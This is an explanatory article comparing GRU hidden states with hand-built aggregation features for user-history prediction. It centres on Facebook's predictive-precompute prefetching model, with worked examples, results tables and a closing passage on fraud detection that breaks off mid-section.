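# Recurrent hidden states and hand-built aggregation features: what deployed prediction models gain and lose in interpretability

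## How prediction models summarise a user's history

Many services log what each user does and use the log to make predictions, such as whether someone who opens an app will visit a certain tab, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or whether a customer is about to leave. The log grows with every event, and its length differs from user to user. Most classical prediction models, including logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees (which add up the predictions of many small decision trees), need the same number of inputs every time. The service must therefore first convert each log into a fixed-length list of numbers.

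Engineers can summarise a user's history by writing rules that compute counts, sums and averages from past events. The results are called aggregation features. Engineers can also train a recurrent network, a neural network that reads events in order and updates a stored vector, the hidden state, after each one. The hidden state is the network's only memory of the past. It often predicts better than the hand-written rules, as Facebook found when it replaced access counts with a recurrent network in a system that loads app content ahead of time. But its numbers are very hard to interpret. *Predictive Precompute with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ma, 2020), which describes the Facebook system, calls hidden states "almost entirely 'black-box'" and aggregation functions "easily human-interpretable".

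### Aggregation features

An engineer who writes an aggregation feature chooses a statistic, a period to look back over, and a condition that decides which past events are relevant. Let the current time be t and the current context c (the open tab, say, or the merchant). Past event i has time tᵢ, context cᵢ and amount vᵢ. Over a window of length W, the usual statistics are:

- count: the number of events with t − tᵢ ≤ W and cᵢ matching c
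- sum: the total of vᵢ over those events
- ratio: one count divided by another, such as visits to a tab divided by openings of the app
- time since the last event: t minus the latest tᵢ whose context matches

The number of aggregation features grows quickly. Wang and colleagues count accesses and sessions, and compute the ratio of the two, over the last 28 days, 7 days, 1 day and 1 hour. They repeat each calculation for every subset of the context variables on which a past session can match the current one. Two context variables have four subsets (neither, the first, the second, both), so this gives 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 features, not counting the times since the last event.

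In fraud detection, such features are called profiles. A typical set, in *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019), contains the number and total amount of a card holder's transactions over 24 hours, the same two figures by country, and similar figures for the payment terminal and card type. The time since the previous transaction is useful because frauds tend to come in bursts, according to *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020). Some streaming systems approximate the sliding time window for these features with one that moves forward in steps, and *Railgun* (2021) warns that sophisticated fraudsters work out the timing of the steps and exploit it.

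Hand-built features remain in use. *Blending Sequential Embeddings, Graphs, and Engineered Features* (2025) describes the fourth-placed entry in the RecSys Challenge 2025, a recommender-systems competition. The team derived more than 300 hand-built features, computing the basic ones over the whole training period and over the last 60, 28, 14 and 7 days, and combined them with learned vectors. *A Rolling-Window Framework for Churn Prediction and Behavioral Driver Identification* (2026) treats gradient-boosted trees on window summaries as a strong and interpretable baseline for sequence models when predicting which customers will leave.

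*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on projects in five fields where the features confused the experts who had to use them. Six clinicians who tried a model of complications after heart surgery found some aggregated features harder to interpret than the raw signal; they often found the pulse trace more useful than the mean pulse. The paper divides interpretability into several properties. A readable feature uses terms the user knows. An understandable one refers to a real-world quantity that the user can reason about. A trackable feature can be traced back to the raw data, and a simulatable one comes with enough information for the user to recompute it. "Total miles travelled per year" is simulatable, but "yearly miles travelled" is only trackable, since it might be a total, a mean or a trend. Logins in the last 7 days would have all four properties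 for most people, but unit 57 of a hidden state isn't readable.

### The hidden state and the GRU

A recurrent network replaces the list of rules with one learned update. When an event arrives, the network combines a description of the event, x, with the old hidden state, h, and computes a new hidden state, h′, of the same length. The simplest version is h′ = tanh(Wx + Uh), where W and U are matrices of learned weights and tanh squashes each entry into the range −1 to 1. This version overwrites the entire hidden state at every step, which makes it hard to train on long dependencies.

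The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, adds learned gates that control how much each entry keeps. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it for translation. One step takes four calculations, given here in the form that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, use:

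| Quantity | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Update gate | z = σ(W₁x + U₁h) | sets how far new content replaces the old value of each unit |
| Reset gate | r = σ(W₂x + U₂h) | sets how much of each old value enters the new content |
| Candidate | g = tanh(W₃x + U₃(r ⊙ h)) | computes the new content |
| New state | h′ = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ g | blends old and new, unit by unit |

A unit is one entry of the hidden state. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A unit whose update gate is 0.1 keeps nine tenths of its old value and adds one tenth of the candidate. In the original paper z weights the old state instead, so a high update gate means "keep" in some papers and "overwrite" in others. Cho and colleagues compare the unit to a leaky integrator, a running total that drains at some rate, though in a GRU the rate can change at every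 event. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is an older gated design with a separate memory cell and independent gates for forgetting and adding.

For a user log, x describes one event. Wang and colleagues feed in the context of each session, whether the user opened the tab, and the time since the previous session. They include the time because sessions can be seconds or days apart. They regard many feature-engineering techniques as attempts to build by hand the encoding that the network learns. The training target can also be the whole history rather than a single prediction. *Encode Me If You Can* (2025) trains a GRU to compress a user's full history into one vector from which a decoder must reconstruct the sequence of events.

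### Two decayed counts and their mixture

Suppose a log records whether a user opened a tab in each of four sessions: 1, 0, 1, 1. The plain count is 3. It is also 3 for the log 1, 1, 1, 0, although that user skipped the tab last time. A decayed count separates the two. At each session it shrinks the old total by a factor a and adds the new access flag A:

h′ = a·h + A

With a = 0.5, the first log ends at 1.625 and the second at 0.875. With a = 0.9, old accesses lose weight more slowly, and the first log ends at 2.629. Setting a = 1 gives the plain count. A GRU unit computes the same quantity, up to a constant factor, when its update gate stays at 1 − a and its candidate tracks the access flag.

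Both decayed counts are easy to describe. The fast one (a = 0.5) reflects the last few sessions, and the slow one (a = 0.9) reflects a longer habit. The model could instead store only their sum and their difference (slow minus fast).

| Session | A | Plain count | Fast, a = 0.5 | Slow, a = 0.9 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
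| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.81 | 3.06 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.625 | 2.629 | 4.254 | 1.004 |

The new pair holds the same information, since half of (sum + difference) is the slow count and half of (sum − difference) is the fast one. The model can also update the pair directly, without ever computing the original counts:

- sum′ = 0.7·sum + 0.2·difference + 2A
- difference′ = 0.2·sum + 0.7·difference

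Suppose the prediction depends on a score of 0.6 × fast + 0.4 × slow, which is 2.027 for this user. A readout (the last step, from stored numbers to prediction) that computes 0.5 × sum − 0.1 × difference, where sum is fast + slow and difference is slow − fast, gives the same score on every possible log, so no accuracy test could tell the models apart. Yet no analyst would have asked for the difference as a feature or had a name for it. A new access has no immediate effect on it, then contributes 0.4 after one session, 0.56 after two and 0.604 after three, and fades from there.

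### Why hidden states are hard to read

Sum and difference were one choice among infinitely many. If a linear recurrence h′ = Mh + Bx has a linear readout y = Ch, then for every invertible matrix V, the model with matrices V⁻¹MV, V⁻¹B and CV gives the same outputs for the same inputs. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) states this as a lemma and uses it to look for a form that is faster to compute, and *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) describes it as an inherent redundancy. The coordinates of such a model have no fixed meaning, because another set would have worked equally well. The lemma does not determine which set training will produce. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in transformers, a different kind of network, coordinates that should be arbitrary were special in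 practice, and they tentatively attributed this to the training algorithm.

Hidden units can be freely remixed only if the recurrence is linear. Tanh acts on each unit separately, so mixing units before applying it gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. For example, tanh(1 + 1) is 0.96, but tanh(1) + tanh(1) is 1.52. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag studied networks of the form h′ = Dh + tanh(Mh + Bx), with D diagonal and a linear readout, that start from a zero state. They proved that, outside a small set of exceptional weights, two such networks with identical input–output behaviour can differ only in the order of their units and the signs of some of them. Their companion note, *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, extends the result to other starting states for networks without the D term.

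These theorems do not cover the GRU, but its equations suggest the same conclusion. If two units have update gates of 0.1 and 0.5, they keep 0.9 and 0.5 of their old values, like the slow and fast counts above. The update for their sum must then include 0.2 times their difference, as in the formula for sum′. The GRU's blending step cannot supply this cross term because each gate multiplies only its own unit, and the candidate could supply it only through a tanh. Reordering the units or flipping their signs still leaves the GRU's output unchanged if the weights change to match. Approximate mixing also remains possible where two units' gates move together and the inputs to tanh stay small, because tanh is nearly linear around zero.

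A GRU's gates restrict how a unit changes but not what it represents, so they don't make the units interpretable. The readout can combine all the units, so the model can spread a quantity such as "visits this week" across forty of them without losing accuracy. According to *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), elementwise functions such as tanh may cause activations to cluster along the unit axes, but this is only a tendency, and a cluster need not correspond to anything a person would name.

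Early studies of networks trained on text found some units with a readable function, but also a good deal of information spread across many units. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code, and found single cells with an obvious function. One tracked line length by starting high on each new line and falling with every character. Others switched on inside quotation marks, or grew stronger with the indentation of the code. One cell tracked a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. Some forget gates stayed near 1 almost all the time, so their cells summed their inputs with almost no loss, much like a plain count. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) later reported counting cells in networks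 trained on artificial bracket languages.

Two years after Karpathy's paper, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* that, more commonly, a single word changes almost every unit, and a single unit can respond strongly to a whole set of words. This is compatible with Karpathy's findings, because we can learn little about the hundreds of other cells from one picked by hand. Quotation marks and line breaks are also unusually clear-cut, so I expect fewer cells with a clear meaning in a model of purchases or app visits. Partly for this reason, some researchers now search for meaningful directions in the whole vector, for example with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a dense vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

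Nonlinear updates also make hidden states harder to interpret. A plain count rises by one with each event, whatever came before it. In a GRU, the earlier history helps to set the gates, so the same purchase may raise a unit's value for one customer and barely change it for another. Ming and colleagues found that a word's effect on a unit varied with the preceding text, so they had to average the effect over all occurrences of the word. Such an average describes how the unit responds in general but can be wrong for a particular case.

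A hidden state also has no fixed time window. A 7-day count drops an event completely on the eighth day, while the slow decayed count never fully drops it, and an access still carries about 5% of its original weight after 28 sessions. In a GRU, the rate of fading differs between units and changes with every event, and an old event can keep affecting the state through the gates it helped to set. An engineer therefore cannot say what period a hidden state covers, which is a problem when a customer asks whether a purchase from last year still affects a score.

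### What people want from an explanation

How much this opacity matters depends on what someone wants to know. A developer may want to know what the model has stored, while a customer or an auditor may want to know why it made a particular prediction. Someone who must act on that prediction may mainly want to check it. *Transparent AI* (2025) uses "interpretability" for the first question and "explainability" for the second, but usage varies. An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another.

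The decayed counts show how much an account of what the model stores can differ from an explanation of its score. A probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from a hidden state, would recover both original counts exactly from the stored pair, 4.254 and 1.004, if someone thought to look for them. The usual way to explain the score of 2.027 is attribution, which measures how much each input contributed to a prediction. Attribution to the stored numbers credits the sum with 2.127 and the difference with −0.100, which is of little use. Attribution to the events credits the latest access with 1.000, the one before it with 0.660 and the first with 0.367, whichever pair the model stores. These event-level figures are exact in a linear model like this one, but in a GRU, where events interact, different attribution methods can divide the credit differently.

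Neither answer lets a person check whether the prediction is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help decision makers only to the extent that they make such a check possible. If a model draws a path through a maze, a person can confirm that it reaches the exit by following the line. A list of the features that weighed most in a forecast of reoffending doesn't allow such a check. The paper tabulates 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the person and the model together clearly beat either alone, and those were the five in which the explanation allowed verification. Three more looked like successes, but showing the model's confidence had worked just as well as the explanation. A fraud-detection study in the table, which used feature-importance explanations, showed no such gain.

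That result is discouraging for aggregation features too. An analyst can confirm that a card made nine purchases in an hour, and so catch a wrong input, but this doesn't show whether the tenth is fraudulent. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions on single cases and allow that faithful explanations may help with debugging. For uses like debugging, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists direct measures: how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour, and how much more often they fix its errors, when they have the explanation.

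### The share of the gap closed

Wang and colleagues end with a suggestion: if researchers could extract interpretable relations from a hidden state, those relations might become new features for a simpler model. The natural test is how much of the recurrent network's lead then disappears. Call this the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (simple model with new features − simple model without) / (recurrent network − simple model without)

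All three scores must use the same metric and test data. If a simple model scores 0.70, a recurrent network 0.80, and the simple model with new features 0.78, the share is 0.08 / 0.10, or 80%. A share above 100% means the simple model with new features outperforms the network, and a negative share means the new features made the simple model worse.

The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the simple model's starting score. If the engineers had started with better counts and a score of 0.76, the same final score of 0.78 would have closed only half the gap, so a neglected baseline makes new features look more impressive. When the network's initial lead is tiny, the denominator is mostly noise. Even a share of 100% does not show that the simple model uses the same information as the network, because two models can reach the same score while making mistakes on different users.

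## Facebook's prefetching model: a GRU in place of access counts

When someone opens a tab in the Facebook app, they wait while a server retrieves and processes the tab's data. The app can remove this wait by fetching the data at startup, but doing so for every tab at every startup uses mobile data and battery, slows the launch, and adds load to Facebook's servers, especially at peak hours. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that the user will open a given tab, and fetch its data early only if the probability exceeds a threshold. They call this predictive precompute. Another Facebook paper, *Jointly Optimize Capacity Latency and Engagement in Large scale Recommendation Systems*, describes prefetching recommendations in a similar way.

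Facebook's existing production model used gradient-boosted trees with aggregation features. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a GRU and compared the two models' accuracy and serving cost, so the case shows quite directly what a company gains by giving up readable features.

### Sessions, contexts and access flags

A session begins when the user opens the app and lasts a fixed 20 minutes. At the start of a session, the model receives the session's context (the time, the number on the tab's unread badge and the active tab). It also receives the user's past sessions, each with its own context and an access flag, which is 1 if the user opened the tab and 0 otherwise. From these inputs, the model estimates the probability that the current session's flag will be 1.

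Wang and colleagues tested their models on this task and two related ones:

| Dataset | Event to predict | Users | Sessions | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileTab | the user opens a certain tab in the mobile app | 1 million | 60.8 million | 11.1% |
| Timeshift | the user needs a certain data query on the website during the next day's peak hours | 1 million | 38.5 million | 7.1% |
| Mobile Phone Use (MPU) | a phone user opens an app within 10 minutes of its notification | 279 | 2.34 million | 39.7% |

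The first two datasets, MobileTab and Timeshift, are random samples of Facebook users over 30 days. In that time, 36% of the users in MobileTab and 42% of those in Timeshift had no accesses. In Timeshift, unlike the other datasets, predictions are made hours in advance so that servers can do the work off-peak. The model has no current context at that point and must rely on the history alone. MPU is a public dataset with few users but very long logs, averaging more than 8,000 notifications per person, compared with about 60 sessions in MobileTab.

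### Fifty-six features for one tab

For MobileTab, the recipe from the previous section gives 48 counts and ratios. Suppose a user opens the app on the Home tab with three unread notifications. The 7-day access rate then has four versions, which cover all sessions of the past week, only those that began on Home, only those with three unread notifications, and only those with both. Wang and colleagues also compute the time since the last session and since the last access. If these too have four versions, they add eight features, for a total of 56. In an earlier workshop paper, they also mention matching on the day of the week, a third variable that would double the total to 112.

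The tree model relies mostly on these features. Wang and colleagues' conference slides list some of its most important inputs, including the page the user came from, the user's access rates over the last day and the last 28 days, the notification count, and the 28-day access rate in sessions with the same previous page or notification count. Removing the access rates lowered the model's quality by more than 15%. An engineer can read this list, judge whether it makes sense, and notice if something that should matter is missing, but could do none of this with a ranking of the GRU's 128 units.

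The simplest model in the comparison uses one historical feature, the user's lifetime access rate. To give new users a starting value, it adds the average rate of all users, α, to the user's past accesses and divides by the number of sessions, including the current one. With α = 0.111, someone who opened the tab in three of nine past sessions gets a prediction of 3.111 / 10, or about 31%. The other two baselines, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, use the full set of features. Wang and colleagues also tried simple neural networks without recurrence on these features and found no significant gain over the trees. This suggests that the GRU's advantage comes from how it processes the history, since a more flexible model of the same counts did not help.

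### How the GRU stores and uses a history

The GRU model keeps 128 numbers for each user, all of them zero at first. It consists of two functions that run at different times. The update function runs after a session ends and computes a new hidden state with the GRU equations given earlier. The prediction function runs when a session starts and computes a probability from the latest available state. In symbols, where f is the context, A the access flag and t the starting time of a session:

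- update: hᵢ = GRU(hᵢ₋₁; fᵢ, Aᵢ, T(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))
- prediction: P(Aᵢ = 1) = MLP(hₖ; fᵢ, T(tᵢ − tₖ))

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network with no memory. T assigns each time gap to one of 50 buckets on a logarithmic scale, because gaps range from seconds to weeks. A gap of one minute falls in bucket 13, an hour in 27, a day in 37 and 30 days in 49. So the network can distinguish one minute from two, but not 22 days from 23.

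The prediction uses hₖ rather than hᵢ₋₁ because the previous session may not be over. Suppose a user opens the app at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:25. At 9:25, the first session has ended and its access flag is available. The second will not end until 9:30, so the user may still open the tab during it. The prediction at 9:25 must therefore use the state after the 9:00 session and the 25 minutes since that session began. Wang and colleagues apply the same delay in training, with a little extra for processing time. Otherwise the network would learn to rely on outcomes that aren't yet available in the live system.

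Before making the prediction, the model adjusts the state to the current context:

h′ = hₖ ⊙ (1 + L(fᵢ, T(tᵢ − tₖ)))

L is a learned linear function that produces one number per unit. If it gives 0.4 for a unit with value 0.5, the unit's value becomes 0.7. An output of 0 leaves the value unchanged, and an output of −1 makes it 0. Wang and colleagues took the idea from a recurrent video recommender and report that it improved their results meaningfully. The adjustment lets the same history affect the prediction differently on the Home tab and the Messages tab, much as context matching does in the hand-built features.

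The multiplication also makes the state harder to interpret. If L gives −1.5 for some context, the unit's value changes sign, so a high value could raise the predicted probability on one tab and lower it on another. The adjusted state and the context then pass through a layer of 128 units, which can combine them nonlinearly. Someone who knows what a unit stores therefore still can't tell how it affects a prediction without knowing the context.

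Wang and colleagues found that GRUs did better than LSTMs and plain tanh networks on all three datasets, at least without much tuning. Stacking several GRUs brought no meaningful improvement. They computed the training loss only over the last 21 of the 30 days, because including the first days gave too much weight to predictions based on almost no history. For MobileTab and Timeshift, they tested all models on the final seven days of data from users kept out of training. For MPU, which had only 279 users, they split the users into four groups and tested on each group in turn.

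### Accuracy offline and in the live app

In prefetching, precision is the share of early fetches that the user turns out to need, so low precision wastes computing. Recall is the share of the user's visits for which the data was already there, and when it is low, people wait more often. Lowering the threshold for prefetching raises recall but usually reduces precision.

PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1. A model that ranks sessions at random scores about the positive rate, which is roughly 0.11 on MobileTab, 0.07 on Timeshift and 0.40 on MPU. Scores in different columns below are therefore not comparable.

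| Model | MobileTab PR-AUC | Timeshift PR-AUC | MPU PR-AUC | MobileTab recall | Timeshift recall | MPU recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime access rate | 0.470 | 0.260 | 0.591 | 0.413 | 0.124 | 0.811 |
| Logistic regression | 0.546 | 0.290 | 0.683 | 0.596 | 0.153 | 0.906 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.578 | 0.311 | 0.686 | 0.616 | 0.176 | 0.917 |
| GRU | 0.596 | 0.335 | 0.767 | 0.642 | 0.209 | 0.977 |

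Recall is measured at a threshold where precision is 50%. The GRU has the best score in every column, and its PR-AUC exceeds the trees' by a relative 3.1% on MobileTab, 7.7% on Timeshift and 11.8% on MPU.

On MobileTab, replacing the lifetime access rate with the GRU raises PR-AUC by 0.126, and the trees achieve 0.108 of that gain, or 86%. The trees achieve 68% of the gain on Timeshift and 54% on MPU. The share may be lowest on MPU because its logs are long, and a history of 8,000 notifications may contain many more patterns than a fixed list of counts can express. But the datasets also differ in other ways, and three are too few to establish the cause.

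For the live app, Wang and colleagues set the threshold to aim for 60% precision. At that level, recall was about 51.1% for the GRU and 47.4% for the trees, which amounts to 7.81% more successful prefetches with the GRU. Out of 1,000 visits to the tab, the data would be ready for about 511 with the GRU and 474 with the trees. Because both models have the same precision, the GRU also makes more prefetches in total, about 852 against 790, and about 25 more of them go unused. Wang and colleagues state that in practice latency falls almost linearly as recall rises, but they don't report how many seconds the GRU saved or whether people used the tab more.

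### How much of the lead the counts recover

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure their contribution. They trained the trees on MPU with three sets of features: the context alone, the context with elapsed times, and both of these with the counts and ratios. Taking the context-only trees as the simple model, we can compute the share of the gap closed:

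| Model and features | PR-AUC | Share of the gap closed | Recall at 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, context only | 0.588 | 0% | 0.848 |
| Trees, plus elapsed times | 0.642 | 30% | 0.883 |
| Trees, plus counts and ratios | 0.686 | 55% | 0.917 |
| GRU | 0.767 | 100% | 0.977 |

The calculation for the third row is (0.686 − 0.588) / (0.767 − 0.588) = 0.098 / 0.179, or 55%. Using recall instead of PR-AUC gives 53%. So readable features recover a little over half of the GRU's lead over a model with no history. The elapsed times alone recover 30%, although they are among the simplest features. The context-only trees have a slightly lower PR-AUC than the lifetime access rate, which ignores context and scores 0.591.

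Readable features might still capture some of the other 45%. The engineers chose the windows and statistics in advance, using a recipe meant for any prefetching task, and nobody examined the GRU for ideas for new features. The comparison is also a little uneven. Wang and colleagues trained logistic regression, and by their description the trees as well, only on sessions from the last seven days, so that the 28-day counts had time to accumulate. The GRU learned from its errors over 21 days. Some of its lead could come from the additional training examples, particularly on a dataset with so few users.

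An earlier study of the same 279 phone users found that a recurrent network scored only slightly higher than trees. *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* (Katevas, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2017) compared trees trained on 145 hand-built features with an LSTM trained on nearly raw phone data, such as app launches, screen unlocks and noise levels. On the test data, the trees scored 0.702 and the LSTM 0.705, a difference that was not statistically significant. For users left out of training, the scores were 0.695 and 0.702.

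Katevas and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen opened notification above a randomly chosen ignored one. They computed it separately for each user and each category of app, then averaged the results. Correctly predicting that one person opens more notifications than another, or that people open more messages than game alerts, therefore doesn't raise the score. It can raise the PR-AUC that Wang and colleagues report, because they pool all predictions before computing it. Part of their GRU's lead may come from better estimates of how often each person opens each app. However, the studies also differ in their features and in the number of notifications (446,268 against 2.34 million), so it is hard to say which difference matters most. At the least, the 45% that remained in the ablation depends on how one sets up the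 comparison.

Katevas and colleagues also compared what data the two models rely on. They retrained each model 15 times, leaving out a different sensor each time. Both models' performance fell most without data on notifications, app launches or screen state. The LSTM also did noticeably worse without several others, including time of day and the user's location. This method works equally well for readable and unreadable models, and it can help an engineer decide which data to collect. But it doesn't show what information about app launches the LSTM's state retains, or for how long.

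### Why the more expensive model is cheaper to serve

The GRU model needs about 9.5 times as much computation per prediction as the trees. In their slides, Wang and colleagues give the delay as about 1 millisecond for the GRU and 0.1 milliseconds for the trees. Yet serving predictions with the GRU takes about a tenth of the total resources, because the features accounted for most of what the old system used.

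To make a prediction with the trees, the system needs the current value of every count. Computing the counts from the user's 30-day log at prediction time is impractical because some users have hundreds or thousands of past accesses, so Facebook kept running counts in a database and updated them as events arrived. The system doesn't know which context the next session will have, so it needs separate counts for every combination of context values. The unread badge has 100 possible values (0 to 99). If the app had ten tabs, each count would need 101 × 11 = 1,111 versions, where the extra value in each factor means "any". Wang and colleagues report that the real system can need thousands of database keys per user, and they note in the workshop paper that this makes trillions of keys for billions of users.

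Each MobileTab prediction took about 20 lookups in this database. Wang and colleagues don't list them, but the total would be exactly 20 if there were one for each pair of window and context match, plus one per context match for the elapsed times. The GRU needs one lookup, which returns 128 four-byte numbers, or 512 bytes.

A rough calculation shows how the saving from fewer lookups outweighs the larger model's extra computation. Suppose running the trees takes 1 unit of computing resources. Serving their features takes about two orders of magnitude more, or roughly 100 units, for a total of 101. If 20 lookups take 100 units, one takes 5. The GRU model then uses 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 units, about a seventh of the old total. This is close to the tenfold reduction that Wang and colleagues report, given that "two orders of magnitude" is approximate.

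The saving is specific to this set of features and doesn't show that readable features in general need a lot of computing resources. The decayed counts in the previous section need just one stored number each, and the system can update them without looking at old events. Engineers could keep a few dozen such counts in a single record and retrieve them with one lookup. They could also match contexts more coarsely. Distinguishing only between no unread notifications and some would cut the 1,111 versions in the example to 33. Both changes might reduce accuracy, and Wang and colleagues tested neither, so it is unclear how much of the tenfold saving a less demanding set of readable features would have achieved.

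The GRU needs more data and time to train than the trees. Wang and colleagues regard the MPU dataset, with about 2 million sessions, as a realistic guide to how much data the GRU needs, and training on it took about 10 hours. They could train the trees in minutes on 10,000 examples. The trees may therefore be the better choice for a new tab with little data, or for a smaller company, even if nobody needs to interpret the features.

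### New users, long use and old states

Wang and colleagues compared the GRU and the trees on groups of new users who started with no history. The GRU took about 14 days to reach a steady level of accuracy, and it outperformed the trees throughout. They then monitored the live model for about 90 days, and its precision and recall did not decline, even though its training data covered only 30 days.

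Wang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are stable over long periods, but they showed only that the predictions remain equally good. The states could still drift without making the predictions worse, so anyone interpreting them would need to check whether a given pattern means the same thing on day 90 as on day 10.

Retraining is a bigger problem, because only the network that produced a hidden state can use it. If engineers train a new GRU from scratch, unit 57 may store something different, and the new network can't use the states already stored for hundreds of millions of people. A 7-day count means the same thing in any model, so engineers can replace the trees overnight and keep the database.

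Netflix has measured how large the mismatch can be in a recommender that uses another type of network. In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) compared the vectors that two versions of the model, trained on data two weeks apart, gave to the same users. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.013, but it rose to 0.82 after they transformed both versions into a shared set of coordinates, so much of the apparent change was only a change of coordinates.

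Their correction is exact because the Netflix model scores an item by taking the dot product of the user's and item's vectors, so rotating both vectors together leaves every score unchanged. A GRU doesn't allow this because its gates act on each unit separately. Engineers could still train a function to translate old GRU states into new ones, but it might not preserve all the information the new network uses.

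Wang and colleagues suggest two other solutions, neither of which they tested in production:

- Train the new network with each user's old hidden state as its starting point, in place of zeros. The network would then learn to make use of the old states as it learns the task.
- Keep the GRU and the stored states as they are, and retrain only the prediction function. This is much faster, but the model can't start to remember anything that the old GRU discarded.

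Related problems occur in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and may replay stored experience. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied what happens when a recurrent network's weights have changed since it stored a state, and developed a training strategy to deal with the outdated states. Their network learned to play Atari games, so the results may not carry over to user histories, but they are a reason to test the first suggestion before relying on it.

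Given the 14-day warm-up, a third option is to run both models side by side for two weeks while the new states build up from zero. This requires neither translation nor old logs, but it doubles updating and storage during that time.

Retraining also affects interpretation. If an analyst found that some direction in the hidden state tracks visits in the past week, they would have to start again once the GRU was retrained. Freezing the GRU, Wang and colleagues' second suggestion, would preserve the finding. They don't mention this advantage, which would help anyone who wants to explain a deployed recurrent model over several years.

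### What an explanation would be for

A wrong prediction has small consequences. Either the app fetches data that nobody looks at, or the user waits as long as they would have without prefetching. Users don't normally know that the app made a prediction, and they have little reason to contest it. Facebook also finds out within about 20 minutes whether the prediction was right, even if the app didn't fetch the data. It can therefore check the model's accuracy on millions of sessions a day without understanding how the model made any of its predictions.

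The engineers are the people most likely to want an explanation of this model, and that seems to be common for deployed models. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the explanation methods organisations had deployed served machine-learning engineers debugging a model, rather than the people the model affected. Even engineers may not give explainability much priority. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations. Those with personalised recommenders in production rarely prioritised explainability, because daily operations came first.

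Readable features would help Facebook most in debugging. If a faulty app release stopped recording visits to the tab, an engineer using aggregation features would see the one-day access rate fall to zero for everyone on that release, and would know where to look. With the GRU, the engineer would see worse accuracy and a shift in 128 unnamed numbers, and would find the fault only by thinking to check the raw events. Recovery would also be harder with the GRU. Engineers can fix a 7-day count by recomputing it from corrected logs or waiting a week. A hidden state has no fixed window, so they would have to replay the user's history or accept that the false events will fade at an unknown rate.

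Explanations could also help show why some users get worse predictions. Wang and colleagues weight each session equally in training, though they note that other weightings are possible. People who open the app often therefore influence the model more than those who seldom do. Comparing recall between groups would be enough to show whether infrequent users wait longer, but explaining why would require some knowledge of what the hidden state stores about them.

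Wang and colleagues list the "black-box" hidden state as a drawback, next to the longer training and the need for more data, but it didn't stop them from deploying the GRU. For prefetching, that seems a reasonable decision. (By 2026 Facebook's parent company had moved towards larger models for at least one other task, since Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes ranking ads with a network that weighs a user's past behaviours against each ad.)

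No published follow-up appears to have extracted new features from the prefetching model's hidden state, as Wang and colleagues proposed. *MEME* (2020) describes a fairly similar general method. It groups a recurrent network's hidden states into clusters, which people can name as concepts, such as "sick", "healthy" and "uncertain" for a medical model. For a tab, the clusters might be regular visitors, people who only respond to the badge, and people who have stopped coming. The method then trains one simple function per concept to predict the next concept from the new input. This second step is important because a feature saves no work if engineers must run the GRU to compute it. A simpler model needs a rule that applies directly to the log.

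The MPU data would be good for testing the proposal, since they are public and the GRU's lead is largest there. The trees with all their current features score 0.686 and the GRU 0.767, so new features would have to raise the trees' score to about 0.727 to close half the gap. On MobileTab the gap is only 0.018, and features that closed it would also have to take few resources to serve, or Facebook would lose the tenfold saving that made the GRU attractive.

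## Payment fraud: recurrent states, card profiles and event-level explanations

Mistakes do little harm in prefetching, but when a fraud model is wrong, a bank may refuse a genuine purchase or let a criminal take the money. Analysts also investigate many of the model's alerts, and they can't tell from a score alone where to start. More people therefore have a use for explanations here than at Facebook.

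Researchers at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software, reported replacing card profiles with a GRU in 2020. A year later they published TimeSHAP, a method for attributing a recurrent network's score to individual past events.

### One hidden state per card

A payment system receives transactions from millions of cards in mixed order, so it has to keep their histories apart. Branco, Abreu and colleagues (2020), in *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection*, store one GRU state per card and use the same learned weights for every card. When a payment arrives, the system retrieves the card's state, updates it, computes a fraud score and saves the new state. Where s is the state and x describes the payment:

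- update: sᵢ = GRU(sᵢ₋₁; xᵢ)
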